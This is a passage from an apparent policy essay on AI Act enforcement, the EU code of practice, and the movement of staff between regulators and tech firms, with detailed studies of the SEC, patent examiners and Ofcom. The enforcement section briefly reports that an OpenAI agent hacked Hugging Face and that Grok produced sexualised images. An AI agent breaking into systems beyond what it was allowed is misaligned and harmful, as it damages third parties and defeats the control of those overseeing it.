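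Another criticism concerns the ideas in the code rather than the meetings. Oleart and Flores Moleón (2026), in *How Brussels reproduces Silicon Valley technosolutionism*, compare the AI Act and the code with the ethics guidelines that an EU expert group published in 2019. They look for "sociotechnical imaginaries", which are shared visions of a desirable future that people expect technology to bring about. They read each text closely and sorted passages under eight headings, such as the future promised, the risks named and who is held responsible. Some headings came from theory, and others emerged from the reading.

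Oleart and Flores Moleón conclude that the EU has adopted Silicon Valley's "technosolutionism", the habit of treating social problems as technical ones that the right tool can fix. The 2019 guidelines said that no ethics code can replace ethical reasoning, and they covered social and environmental wellbeing. The code instead calls for reports, tests and version records. On their reading, it treats a model as trustworthy once its developer has documented it properly, which leaves the public little to debate. The code also omits the environmental cost of AI and the workers who label training data. They argue that large technology companies now help produce the rules that govern them, which creates a risk of regulatory capture.

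This resembles cultural capture, but the study cannot show how the outlook got into the text, because it compares finished documents rather than successive drafts and does not use interviews with the people who wrote them. The outlook could also have come from engineers and safety researchers outside industry, who like tests and documentation too. Industry members also sat on the expert group behind the more open-ended 2019 guidelines, so industry participation alone does not explain the difference.

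The focus is also narrower because a code under Article 56 has to implement the duties in Articles 53 and 55, which do not cover working conditions. The public partly needs a technical approach to frontier oversight, because a supervisor cannot find out by public debate whether a model can help make a pathogen. But how much of that risk society should accept is a political question, and the criticism is stronger here because the code lets each provider propose the answer. Oleart and Flores Moleón are also right that enforcement depends on the companies' cooperation, at least while the companies hold most of the evidence.

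### Who signed and who refused

The Commission lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the others are smaller firms for which the safety chapter matters little, since it covers only the most advanced models. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter (Reuters, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, 2025), so it has to show by other means that it meets its transparency and copyright duties.

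Meta refused altogether. It had announced in February 2025, months before the final text existed, that it would not sign, which Nemitz and Oueslati take as a sign that the refusal had little to do with the code's content. Meta did object to the content, however, calling the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper. Other developers also complained. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, warned of rules that were "overly prescriptive, unnecessary and possibly dangerous". The large Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, are also missing from the list of signatories.

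Nemitz and Oueslati argue that the Commission gave companies leverage by treating their signatures as the measure of success. A civil society participant similarly told Corporate Europe Observatory that the code would be "a joke" without the companies, so officials wanted to give them just enough to get them to sign.

Reversing the earlier bargaining model shows how this works: the chairs make the offer, and the company accepts or refuses. Suppose a company expects the Commission to enforce the Act at a strictness of 60, and would find proving compliance in its own way as burdensome as another 10 points of strictness. It will sign any code with a strictness of up to 70. A second company, which expects enforcement at 45 and faces the same burden, will sign only up to 55. If the Commission insists on both signatures, the code can be no stricter than 55. If it accepts the first company's signature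 alone, it can publish a code with a strictness of 70 and require the second company to justify doing anything less.

If officials want everyone to sign, a voluntary code can therefore end up only as strict as the least willing company will accept, much as happened in Australia. The Commission avoided the worst of this by going ahead without Meta. The model also suggests that the threat of enforcement should come before the negotiation. When companies decided whether to sign in 2025, the Commission was still a year away from being able to fine them under these rules.

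### The earlier code on disinformation

The EU had already seen a large platform leave a voluntary code. Facebook, Google, Twitter and Mozilla signed the first Code of Practice on Disinformation in October 2018, together with advertising associations. Industry representatives had written it at the Commission's request, and no specific law backed it. A panel of media, academic and fact-checking representatives objected at the time that the text had no measurable objectives or means of enforcement. The Commission's 2020 assessment found that platforms applied the code unevenly and that it lacked suitable indicators of their progress.

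A stronger version followed in June 2022 with 34 signatories, including fact-checkers and civil society groups. Companies could still choose which commitments to accept. Twitter, now X, withdrew in May 2023, seven months after Musk bought it.

After leaving the code, X was still subject to the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks. These duties began to apply three months later. In December 2023 the Commission opened proceedings against X, partly over its measures against manipulated information. Two years later it fined X €120 million for other breaches, including misleading "verified" badges.

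In February 2025 the Commission and national regulators recognised the disinformation code as a code of conduct under the Digital Services Act, effective from July. Signing remains voluntary, but the independent auditors that the largest platforms must hire each year now also check whether signatories keep their commitments. Oleart and Flores Moleón place both codes in the same European tradition of regulating in partnership with companies.

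The AI code started from a stronger position because the duties were already law when the chairs began drafting. Meta could refuse to sign the code, but it could not opt out of Article 55 for any model the article covers. However, the AI Act does not require yearly independent audits of model providers, so it relies more heavily on the AI Office to check what signatories report.

### From cooperation to enforcement

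The companies that signed the code set up a Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs, to apply the code consistently. The Commission publishes the taskforce's rules of procedure and list of members, which makes it easier to follow than the provider workshops were. But the taskforce discusses what the commitments mean in practice, and interpreting a rule leniently can weaken it as much as drafting it leniently.

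The code leaves much open to interpretation. Commitment 8, for example, requires companies to make clear who is responsible for managing systemic risk. In October 2026, 15 months after the code appeared, the European Commission published a study of what this means, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*. It distinguishes four roles, which are overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance, and gives companies a detailed checklist. Publishing guidance like this lets outsiders see and criticise the AI Office's reading of the code, which they cannot do when officials settle a question in a meeting.

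The duties applied from August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not investigate, order changes or impose fines (Soares 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, describes the AI Office's approach in this period as "very cooperative" (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). This fits Ayres and Braithwaite's advice to begin with persuasion, provided that firmer measures follow.

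Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models for testing and order a company to reduce a risk. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The AI Office used the first of these powers on 24 August, when it sent formal requests for information. The requests came after an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July, and after security incidents at other large laboratories.

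Virkkunen described the requests in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked developers how they stop people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model after release. Separately, it asked more than 30 companies about copyright, choosing those that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions. If a company ignores a formal request, the Commission can send a second one, and ignoring that can lead to a fine.

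Not every developer of advanced models received the questions about security. Virkkunen explained that the Commission had already been in very close dialogue with some of them in recent months. There is a reasonable case for this approach, because the Act allows the AI Office to hold a structured dialogue before it sends a formal request, and a small office doesn't need to request information it already has. Not sending questions to companies that are already in dialogue may also encourage others to talk.

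The exemption could also be an early sign of deference. A company that gives incorrect or misleading information in reply to a formal request risks a fine, but one that does so in an informal conversation may not. Virkkunen did not name the companies that received formal requests or those that were exempt, so outsiders cannot tell whether the exempt companies had answered the same questions in the same detail. The AI Office could settle this by asking every developer of the most advanced models for the same written answers, including those it has good relations with.

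The Commission's public tone became tougher in September. Asked about the incidents with OpenAI's agents, its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents. Regnier also said the Commission was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI. Withdrawing a model that thousands of businesses depend on would be very hard to justify short of a disaster, so smaller steps, such as ordering a better safeguard or fining a company for an incomplete answer, are likely to matter more.

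The AI Office has some sources of information besides the companies' official accounts. It has opened a secure channel for whistleblowers, as well as channels for complaints and for businesses that build on the models, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). A panel of 60 independent experts advises it, and Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, has become its lead scientific adviser. Outsiders can use the channels to alert the regulator, but they cannot enforce the law themselves, as they could under tripartism.

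The AI Office also needs staff to use its new powers. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain for at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose AI by 2030. With so few staff, the AI Office can check only a small part of what companies tell it.

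## Staff who move between companies and regulators

The AI Office's 36-person evaluation unit can check more of what developers report if some of its staff already know how developers build and test models. Many people with that knowledge have worked for a developer, and some will want to do so again. The movement of staff between regulators and the companies they regulate, in either direction, is usually called the revolving door.

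Regulators defend the revolving door with industry as a source of expertise they could not get otherwise, while critics see it as a cause of capture. Both can be right, because the revolving door has several effects, some of which strengthen oversight and some of which weaken it.

| Effect | Who moves | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise brought in | Company staff to the regulator | Recruits find problems that other officials miss |
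| Company outlook brought in | Company staff to the regulator | Recruits question their old employer and its associates less, especially at first |
| Leniency towards a hoped-for employer | Officials to companies | Officials go easy on firms that may hire them, above all when those firms are recruiting |
| Toughness that shows off skill | Officials to companies | Officials who later get good jobs in the industry were stricter than their colleagues |
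| Inside knowledge taken out | Officials to companies | Companies that hire officials get better at anticipating or resisting the regulator |

Several of these effects can occur in the same person. A former member of a trust and safety team may recognize a misleading compliance report because she used to write such reports, but she may also trust her old colleagues too much. Even strong effects may therefore cancel out, and a simple comparison between staff who have moved and staff who have not may show no difference. The better studies look for a pattern that only one of the effects would produce.

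### Officials with an eye on their next job

Much of the evidence comes from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. *The SEC Revolving Door and Comment Letters* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) reports that over 400 former SEC employees stated in filings between 2001 and 2010 that they intended to represent someone before the agency.

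deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC’s Enforcement Outcomes?*, a study that a journal published in 2015, traced the careers of 336 SEC trial lawyers. The lawyers had worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of them later joined private law firms, and 58% were still at the SEC when the data ended. Since 93% of cases settled, winning was a poor measure of effort. The researchers looked instead at how much money the SEC collected, whether the lawyer also referred the case for criminal prosecution, and whether the charges named the chief executive.

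Lawyers who left for private firms had obtained more money in cases that involved damages, but otherwise did not differ from their colleagues. The pattern was clearer among those who joined firms that often defend clients against the SEC. Compared with lawyers who joined a firm at the median for such work, those who joined one at the 75th percentile had obtained 28% higher damages. Their cases were also 6.8% more likely to involve criminal proceedings and 7.4% more likely to include charges against the chief executive. This fits the idea that lawyers are tough in order to show their skill, because specialist firms have the most use for lawyers who know how to win such cases.

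The best lawyers may have been both tougher and more likely to get good jobs, so deHaan and colleagues controlled for experience and for an Ivy League law degree. They also argue that ability doesn't explain everything, because good lawyers who left for other kinds of firm were not tougher. There were some signs of leniency among lawyers bound for specialist firms, who got weaker results on a few measures if they worked in Washington, close to the SEC's senior officials, or if their future firm already employed many former SEC staff.

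The study covers only cases that the SEC decided to bring. An official who wanted to please a future employer could drop an investigation before it led to charges, and the SEC does not release data on investigations that end without charges. The averages could also hide individual favours. The watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO) reports in *Revolving Regulators* that the SEC's own inspector general found cases in which the revolving door seemed to have helped stave off action, including some involving the bank Bear Stearns and the Stanford Ponzi scheme.

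Patent examiners provide the strongest evidence of leniency. They decide whether an invention deserves a patent, and many leave for the law firms that file applications. After two years an examiner earned roughly $75,000 to $104,000 in 2024, while a new patent attorney could earn up to $160,000. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, linked over a million decisions to the examiners who made them and to the firms that later hired those examiners. Their model is

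y = θx + η + ε.

Here y is the protection an examiner gives a firm's application, and x is how much the examiner wants to work for that firm. Together, η and ε are the protection the examiner believes the firm should get, and only η may also affect the wish to work there. If examiners are lenient towards firms they hope to join, θ is above zero. This leniency is hard to detect because of η. An examiner may come to admire a firm because its applications are good, and would then grant it many patents and later join it even if θ were zero.

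Tabakovic and Wollmann dealt with this in several steps:

- They compared how the same examiner treated different firms and how the same firm fared with different examiners. The patent office distributes applications within each technical unit more or less at random, so examiners could not pick easy ones from firms they liked. Examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to the firms that later hired them.
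- They left out the hiring firm and looked at its neighbours, which an examiner who wanted to live in that area might also have hoped to join. Grant rates were 6.2% to 11% higher for firms in the same postal district.
- They used the location of each examiner's university, which helps to predict where the examiner will later work. Examiners who left for law firms were more generous to firms near their old university, and examiners who stayed at the patent office were not.
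- They compared good and bad years for jobs. The favouritism was strongest when firms were hiring.

The patents also seem to have been weaker, since later patents cited them 21% to 27% less often than others. Together these results are hard to explain unless examiners had some wish to please prospective employers. They don't show that anyone made a deal, because an unspoken understanding or a social norm would produce the same results. Tabakovic and Wollmann also acknowledge that the prospect of a better job may make examiners work harder overall, but they cannot use their data to compare that benefit with the harm from favouritism.

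### Bank regulators and the firms that hire them

*The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) uses about 34,000 online CVs of people who had worked for American bank regulators to test two explanations for why staff move between regulators and banks. If officials trade leniency for jobs, fewer of them should leave for banks when enforcement is tough. If they learn complicated rules at the regulator and then sell that knowledge, which the paper calls "regulatory schooling", both arrivals and departures should rise when enforcement is intense. Both rose, arrivals by more than departures.

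Lucca and colleagues call this evidence somewhat naive, because total flows of staff cannot show whether a particular official was lenient towards a particular bank. The schooling explanation also implies that if officials profit later from knowing complicated rules, they have a reason to favour them, whether or not the rules make anyone safer.

Shive and Forster (2017), in *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, studied the firms that hire former regulators, using the careers of executives at American financial firms from 2001 to 2015. Share prices rose by an average of 0.6%, adjusted for the industry, on the day a firm announced such a hire. Investors evidently valued these hires, but they could have done so whether they thought the firm was buying expertise or favours.

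The firms' later behaviour suggests that they hired former regulators more for expertise than for favours. In the quarter after a firm hired an executive from its own regulator, its firm-specific share price volatility fell by about 7.5% of the average level, and it had less debt relative to its capital. Shive and Forster found no such change when the new executive had no regulatory experience or came from an agency that did not regulate the firm. They also found little sign of lighter enforcement or lower fines in the two years before and after the hire. Because they could count only enforcement that agencies had made public, they conclude only that any exchange of favours "is not flagrant".

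Officials can therefore take a regulator's standards into a company, and a frontier AI developer that hires a government evaluator may get better at testing its own models. But the evaluator may also know which tests the government plans to run. In a similar case in American auditing, former staff of the audit regulator who had moved to the accounting firm KPMG leaked the regulator's inspection plans to the firm. None of the studies above measures such damage well, because it begins after the official has left.

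### Recruits who bring a company's outlook

Much of the public argument about online safety and AI concerns people who move in the other direction, from companies to regulators. *Conflicted Regulators* (Kubic, Toynbee and Silva, 2024) studied SEC accountants who read companies' published accounts and question anything that looks wrong. Most had worked for one of the four large accounting firms that audit most public companies, so they often reviewed accounts their old employer had approved.

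The researchers used freedom of information requests to get the work histories of over 250 of these accountants, and matched them with more than 19,000 reviews. They then picked out accounts that the company later corrected, which therefore certainly contained an error. In their working paper, review teams that included someone with a link to the auditor were about 30% less likely to catch the error. The gap is even larger in the published version, where teams with a linked reviewer caught 16% to 19% of errors, depending on the team's size, while other teams caught 32%, according to McCombs School of Business' *Revolving Doors Weaken SEC Oversight*.

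Linked reviewers asked fewer questions about the parts of the accounts that turned out to be wrong, and the questions they did ask led to a correction less often. The effect was strongest in their first three to five years at the SEC, and weaker if they had held another job before joining it from their former employer. It appeared even though their only link to the company under review was that it was a client of that employer. Toynbee emphasises in *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?* that these officials had no financial incentive and no continuing relationship with either firm. This makes an inherited outlook, a form of cultural capture, a more plausible explanation than self-interest.

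The study measures how much reviews suffer when people check work connected to their old firm. It gives little evidence about how well the SEC would do without the expertise of accountants from industry, so it does not show that the SEC should stop hiring them. About 76% of the people who carried out reviews had a link to one of the four firms, so many reviewers in the better-performing teams also had an industry background, but no link to the particular auditor involved.

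deHaan and colleagues also looked at lawyers who had come to the SEC from private firms, in a smaller set of 195 pairs of lawyers and cases. They found no systematic difference in how tough these lawyers were. But they compared them with all other lawyers, whereas Kubic and colleagues looked for the specific link to a former employer.

### Why the results differ

The patent and SEC enforcement findings can both be true, though they seem to contradict each other, because the researchers tested different things. Tabakovic and Wollmann tested whether an examiner favoured one firm over others, while deHaan and colleagues mainly tested whether lawyers who left were tougher in general. An official could be tough with most companies, which builds a reputation, and still go easy on the one that might offer a job.

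Visibility also matters. A settlement with a large penalty is public, and future employers can see who won it. Patent grants are less conspicuous. A supervisor is supposed to check them, but Tabakovic and Wollmann describe this check as mostly a "rubber stamp", since supervisors have their own cases and targets. Cox and Thomas (2019) point out in *Revolving Elites* that SEC staff work in teams and that several layers of management review their work. This limits what any one lawyer can do for a future employer, so Cox and Thomas regard the people who lead the staff and set the agenda as the greater risk.

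Employers also differ in what they want from the people they hire. A law firm that defends clients against the SEC needs skilled litigators, but a patent examiner can be lenient without looking incompetent. In a summary for the Cato Institute, Tabakovic and Wollmann compare a lenient examiner to an academic referee who gives a sophisticated account of a paper's weaknesses and then recommends publishing it anyway.

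The revolving door is thus safest where decisions are public, several people review them and employers reward toughness. Much of the work in online safety and frontier AI is less visible. An official decides which questions to ask a platform, or an evaluator decides whether a worrying test result deserves another week of work. Outsiders rarely learn which questions were not asked. In this respect the work is less like a lawsuit than like patent examination or the review of company accounts, the two settings where researchers found favouritism.

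### Online safety regulators

Britain has the best-documented movement in online safety. When Parliament was preparing the Online Safety Act, Ofcom had to build a large new operation quickly. Bloomberg's *UK Internet Watchdog Increasingly Led by Ex-Big Tech Executives* (2022) listed three senior recruits:

- Gill Whitehead, who would lead the online safety group, had been a senior director at Google.
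- Sachin Jogia, the chief technology officer, came from Amazon.
- Jessica Zucker, a director of online safety policy, came from Meta, where she had led the misinformation policy team for Europe, the Middle East and Africa.

Ofcom (2022) presented Zucker's "hands-on experience" as a reason for hiring her. The Org's *Gill Whitehead* records that Whitehead ran the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, a joint body of British regulators, between working at Google and joining Ofcom. If the SEC result applies here, that job should have weakened any tendency to see issues from Google's perspective.

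*Online safety role leads to Ofcom hiring frenzy* (Bicheno, 2024) summarises a Financial Times report that Ofcom had hired about 350 people for online safety by January 2024 and planned to add at least 100 more. Job cuts at the large technology companies had made recruiting easier. Zucker told the newspaper that people who still cared about online safety saw Ofcom as the alternative, because there they could do for "an entire industry" what they had done for a single company. This is one person's account, but it suggests that some recruits may have been dissatisfied with what their companies were doing. Bicheno, who is hostile to the Online Safety Act, fears that former company moderators will use their new powers to restrict too much speech, which is the opposite of what worries most critics of the revolving door.

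Data on junior staff are poor. Ofcom's *Freedom of Information request* (2024) disclosed in May that five staff had joined directly from Meta since 2022. Even if all five worked on online safety, they would be under 2% of the 350 staff in that area. The true figure could be higher, because staff give this information voluntarily and Ofcom records only their most recent employer, which would exclude someone who left Meta for a consultancy and then joined Ofcom.

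The person who had requested the data then asked what share of the people writing the rules came from regulated companies. In June 2024 Ofcom refused to answer on grounds of cost, because staff would have had to read 334 CVs to cover 2020 and 2021 (*Freedom of Information request*, 2024). It did confirm that, apart from Zucker, who was a director, the recruits from Meta held jobs ranging from policy associate to policy manager. The Online Safety Group grew from 202 members in March 2024 to 283 by the end of November 2025 (*Freedom of Information request*, 2025). The March 2024 figure is lower than 350 because it excludes lawyers, researchers and others elsewhere in Ofcom who also work full time on online safety.

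Former company staff have also joined Ofcom's board. In November 2024 Ofcom announced that Richard Allan would become a non-executive director for four years. Allan had spent ten years as a vice-president of public policy at Facebook, where he supervised more than 70 policy staff, according to MLex's *Former Facebook public policy head to join UK online safety regulator's board* (2024). Unlike Zucker, whose old job was partly to restrict what people could post, Allan came from lobbying, where the job is to put the company's case to governments. However, a part-time board member doesn't normally run investigations.

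People have also moved from Ofcom to companies. In April 2020 Facebook hired Tony Close, who had worked at Ofcom for 17 years and was its director of content standards. Moore (2020) reported in *Facebook poaches social media regulator Tony Close from Ofcom* that he had been heavily involved in planning the online safety rules. A former colleague told the newspaper that Close had been "privy to all their thinking about online harms". Close stepped back from work on the rules once he was in talks with Facebook. After he resigned, Ofcom cut off his access to its systems and put him on three months' gardening leave, during which an employee is paid but does not work.

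Ofcom's *Freedom of Information request* (2026) counted four people at director level or above who had left Ofcom since 2021 and joined a company it regulates. The count includes only the cases Ofcom knows about. Ofcom also regulates broadcasting, telecoms and post, so some of the four may have had nothing to do with online safety.

The Irish Data Protection Commission enforces EU privacy law against Meta, Google and other companies with European headquarters in Dublin. In 2025 the Irish government appointed Niamh Sweeney, who had previously lobbied for Facebook and WhatsApp, as one of the regulator's three commissioners. That October the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, complained to the European Commission that the appointment did not meet the EU's requirements on independence. EU law requires data protection authorities to act with complete independence and their members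 to remain free from outside influence, so the complaint did not depend on showing that Sweeney had favoured anyone.

Regulators who previously worked in the technology industry evidently don't always defer to it. Julie Inman Grant worked for Microsoft, Twitter and Adobe before she became Australia's eSafety Commissioner in 2017, yet she refused two of the industry's first-round codes and wrote her own rules instead. Her case alone is weak evidence about how recruits from industry behave in general.

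### AI developers and public bodies

The main public testers of frontier AI are the UK AI Security Institute and a centre in the US Commerce Department. Both mainly evaluate models and do research rather than enforce rules. A lenient evaluator could still do harm, because ministers and regulators may rely on its results.

The British institute hired from the leading developers at the start. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, had worked on governance at OpenAI. The American body did the same in 2024, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, had led work at OpenAI on making language models follow human intentions. Elizabeth Kelly, the US institute's first director, moved the other way and joined Anthropic in 2025.

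The US government then renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead it. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that the department chose Chris Fall instead while Burns was going through the formalities of joining. A department official explained only that it had decided to go in another direction, so the episode is not evidence that anyone was worried about a conflict of interest.

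Fall had spent nearly four years at the research nonprofit MITRE, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*, and had earlier been an Energy Department official. He resigned in July, about three months after his appointment, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). By November the centre had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported. Officials there had also recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

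Keeping people from AI developers out of the top job therefore did not make the American centre secure. Politicians can also put pressure on an evaluator, either in line with what companies want or against it. The halt in publishing makes either kind of influence harder to spot.

Less is publicly known about staff movement at the EU's AI Office. Its lead scientific adviser came from a university, and the debate about its ties to industry has focused on consultants and workshops rather than on staff. Under EU staff rules, people who leave must tell their institution about any new job they plan to take within two years, and the institution can forbid the job or attach conditions if it conflicts with their earlier work.

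There seem to be no published counts of staff who have moved between developers and any of these three bodies. Beaty (2026) keeps a list, *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials*, for the Revolving Door Project, an American campaign group. The list covers Biden administration officials in general, so it cannot show how many government evaluators have joined AI developers, or what share of all evaluators they make up.

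### Changed decisions or only an opportunity

There is no good evidence that any of these moves changed a decision. Close's move is the nearest to a case of someone taking inside knowledge to a company, since he knew Ofcom's early thinking and Facebook hired him to deal with content regulation. But Ofcom did not yet regulate online companies, and nobody has shown that Facebook obtained a weaker rule by hiring him. The month before he left Ofcom, Close had also praised Facebook's handling of false Covid-19 news to a parliamentary committee. That could look like an attempt to please a future employer, or it could simply have been his opinion.

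Campaigners allege that Ofcom weakened at least one measure, on how fast platforms must take down illegal content. But Good Law Project's *Ofcom are cosying up to big tech* focuses on Ofcom's meetings with companies rather than on its staff's previous jobs.

The lack of evidence here is not very reassuring, because few people could have found any. To detect a bias at the SEC, Kubic and colleagues needed each reviewer's work history, a record of who reviewed what, and a set of errors that later came to light. Ofcom has incomplete data on work history, and in 2024 it held no information on staff who had left for Meta.

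The small number of frontier AI models also makes bias hard to detect. The SEC study used over 19,000 reviews, while a few developers release perhaps dozens of advanced models in a year. Even a bias as large as the one at the SEC could go unnoticed for a long time. If evaluators with a link to the developer catch 18% of serious flaws and others catch 32%, and each group examines 20 models with a serious flaw, the first would catch three or four and the second six or seven. That difference could easily be due to chance. A public body that waits for statistical proof before managing conflicts of interest would probably never act.

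### Cooling-off periods, recusal and pay

A cooling-off period temporarily bars someone who has changed jobs from certain work. For people who arrive from industry, this usually means staying away from their old employer's affairs. In practice, the SEC seems to do this for a year. In their first year, reviewers had a 3% chance of reviewing a company that their old firm audited, but by the second year they had a 25% chance. Since the bias lasts three to five years, one year looks too short. Toynbee adds that such rules mostly cover direct ties, and so would miss the indirect links her study measured.

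Ofcom's *Colleague Conflicts of Interest Policy* (2024) asks new staff to declare relevant jobs from the past five years, which fits the SEC evidence well. Depending on the case, managers may then keep someone out of a decision, move them off a project or, if necessary, put them on gardening leave, but the policy sets no standard period. Ofcom can therefore use a recruit's knowledge where it sees little risk. However, an outsider cannot tell whether a former Meta employee has stayed away from Meta's cases.

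Recusal, which means staying out of a particular decision, also keeps staff from more of the work when the industry is small. If a supervisor oversees five developers, an evaluator who has worked for two of them would have to stay away from 40% of the work. Putting unconnected colleagues on the same team is less disruptive, but the SEC results suggest that it isn't enough, because teams with one linked reviewer still caught fewer errors. Recusal is hardest for a director who sets priorities for the whole office, because those priorities affect every company, including a former employer, even if the director never decides a case about it.

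Ofcom staff may not directly hold shares in companies that provide services it regulates, such as Meta, Amazon and Google's parent company, though they may hold diversified funds if they have no control over what the fund buys. Staff must declare shares from a previous job that have not yet vested, meaning that they do not fully own them yet, but the ban applies to these shares only once they vest. This exception would matter more at a body that recruits from AI developers, where shares can make up a large part of a researcher's wealth. A recruit could spend months evaluating a former employer while waiting to receive shares whose value depends on how well that company does. The body could deal with this by recusing the recruit from work on the company until the shares vest and the recruit sells them.

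Rules for departing officials have to apply before they leave, because any leniency towards a future employer happens while the official is still in post. Ofcom's group directors, its most senior executives, must report when they apply for a job at a regulated firm. Other directors must report when they accept an offer, and all other staff when they have concluded negotiations. Read narrowly, these rules could let a manager negotiate for a job at a platform while working on its case, without reporting it. The policy also lists expected future employment as a conflict of interest, so the general duty to declare conflicts may apply sooner. A clear duty to report talks when they begin would be safer.

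Restrictions after departure deal mainly with inside knowledge and personal contacts. Their length varies. Close had three months of gardening leave, while British ministers may not lobby the government for two years after leaving office, as an *Advice letter* to the former technology secretary Michelle Donelan explains. Narrow bans are easy to work around. POGO's *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm* says that Robert Khuzami, a former head of SEC enforcement, could not represent clients before the agency for one year, but might still advise his new colleagues behind the scenes.

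Broader bans make it harder to recruit. Suppose an expert plans to spend three years at a regulator on £100,000 a year and then earn £300,000 a year at an AI developer. If a rule makes her wait a year before joining any developer, and she earns £150,000 in another job that year, the rule costs her £150,000, or £50,000 for each year at the regulator. The regulator would have to pay her £150,000 a year to make the post as attractive as before. For someone who stays ten years, the same rule costs only £15,000 a year. A long ban therefore deters short-term specialists most, and AI testing bodies have relied on such people. Despite the favouritism they found, Tabakovic and Wollmann also warn that cooling-off periods can keep talented people from joining.

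Higher pay avoids that problem, reduces the temptation to please a future employer and helps to keep staff. Lucca and colleagues found that about 88% of those who started in bank regulation in 1988 stayed for at least three years, compared with 64% of those who started two decades later. The best educated left soonest, and departures rose when the economy was booming. AI developers are expanding fast and can pay far more than governments, so public bodies are unlikely to match their pay. Higher pay also would not remove a company outlook that a recruit brings along, since that bias appeared in people with nothing to gain.

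A recruit's bias towards a former employer does fade with time, but the recruit's knowledge also goes out of date. Someone who has just left a developer knows how it tests models, where it tends to cut corners and which internal documents to ask for. After five years, the person may judge the old employer more fairly but know much less about how it works. Public bodies can partly avoid this problem by giving new recruits different tasks from the start. A former OpenAI researcher could help design the tests and questions that every developer faces, while people without ties to OpenAI assess its answers.

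## Regular meetings, supervision and voluntary access to models

Staff recruited from industry know how a company worked when they left, but a regulator has to keep talking to the company to learn what it is doing now. Regulators and large platforms therefore meet throughout the year, even when no one suspects a breach. This routine contact is known as supervision. Public bodies that test frontier AI often rely on a similar relationship with developers, but when access is voluntary, the developer can end it.

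### How Ofcom supervises large platforms

A supervised company usually has a named contact at the regulator, who meets its staff regularly, asks about planned products and passes on concerns. Ofcom's *Our approach to online safety supervision and compliance* (2026), written by its two supervision directors, explains how a concern can develop into a formal case. The usual order is roughly this:

1. Ofcom sets out what it expects in guidance, workshops and open letters.
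2. It gathers evidence from its own research, charities, the police and the company, which must answer formal requests for information.
3. It raises the problem with the company, sometimes in a warning letter, and asks for a change.
4. It checks whether the company does what it promised.
5. If the company does not, or if the harm is serious enough, Ofcom opens an investigation that can lead to a fine. In the worst cases it can ask a court to have the service blocked.

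Ofcom can skip steps, carry out an audit, or bring in an independent expert to examine a particular problem. The sequence is close to Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid. In its lessons from regulating video platforms, Ofcom called supervision and engagement its "preference", but said it had quickly escalated cases where a company would not engage.

The Online Safety Act covers more than 100,000 companies, so only a few can have this kind of relationship with Ofcom. Mark Bunting, an Ofcom director, told MPs in April 2025 that about 70 people worked in supervision and about 40 in a technology team, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025).

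### What the public learns about these contacts

Ofcom announces the investigations it opens and publishes edited versions of its final decisions, but outsiders see much less of what happens before an investigation opens. At the same hearing, the committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, asked why Ofcom had been reluctant to disclose which companies it was meeting. Bunting replied that it would be unwise to give a "running commentary" on Ofcom's conversations. Onwurah said she only wanted to know who was meeting whom, and when. Bunting said Ofcom was still working out how to share such information, and Onwurah asked for a written explanation.

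Section 393 of the Communications Act 2003 stops Ofcom from disclosing what it learns about a particular business through its regulatory work, unless the business consents or an exception applies. In February 2026 Ofcom relied on this section to withhold records of its "urgent contact" with X about sexualised images made by the chatbot Grok. It also refused to say whether X had submitted its risk assessment. Freedom of information law has no public interest test for such material, so the seriousness of the harm doesn't affect whether Ofcom can withhold it.

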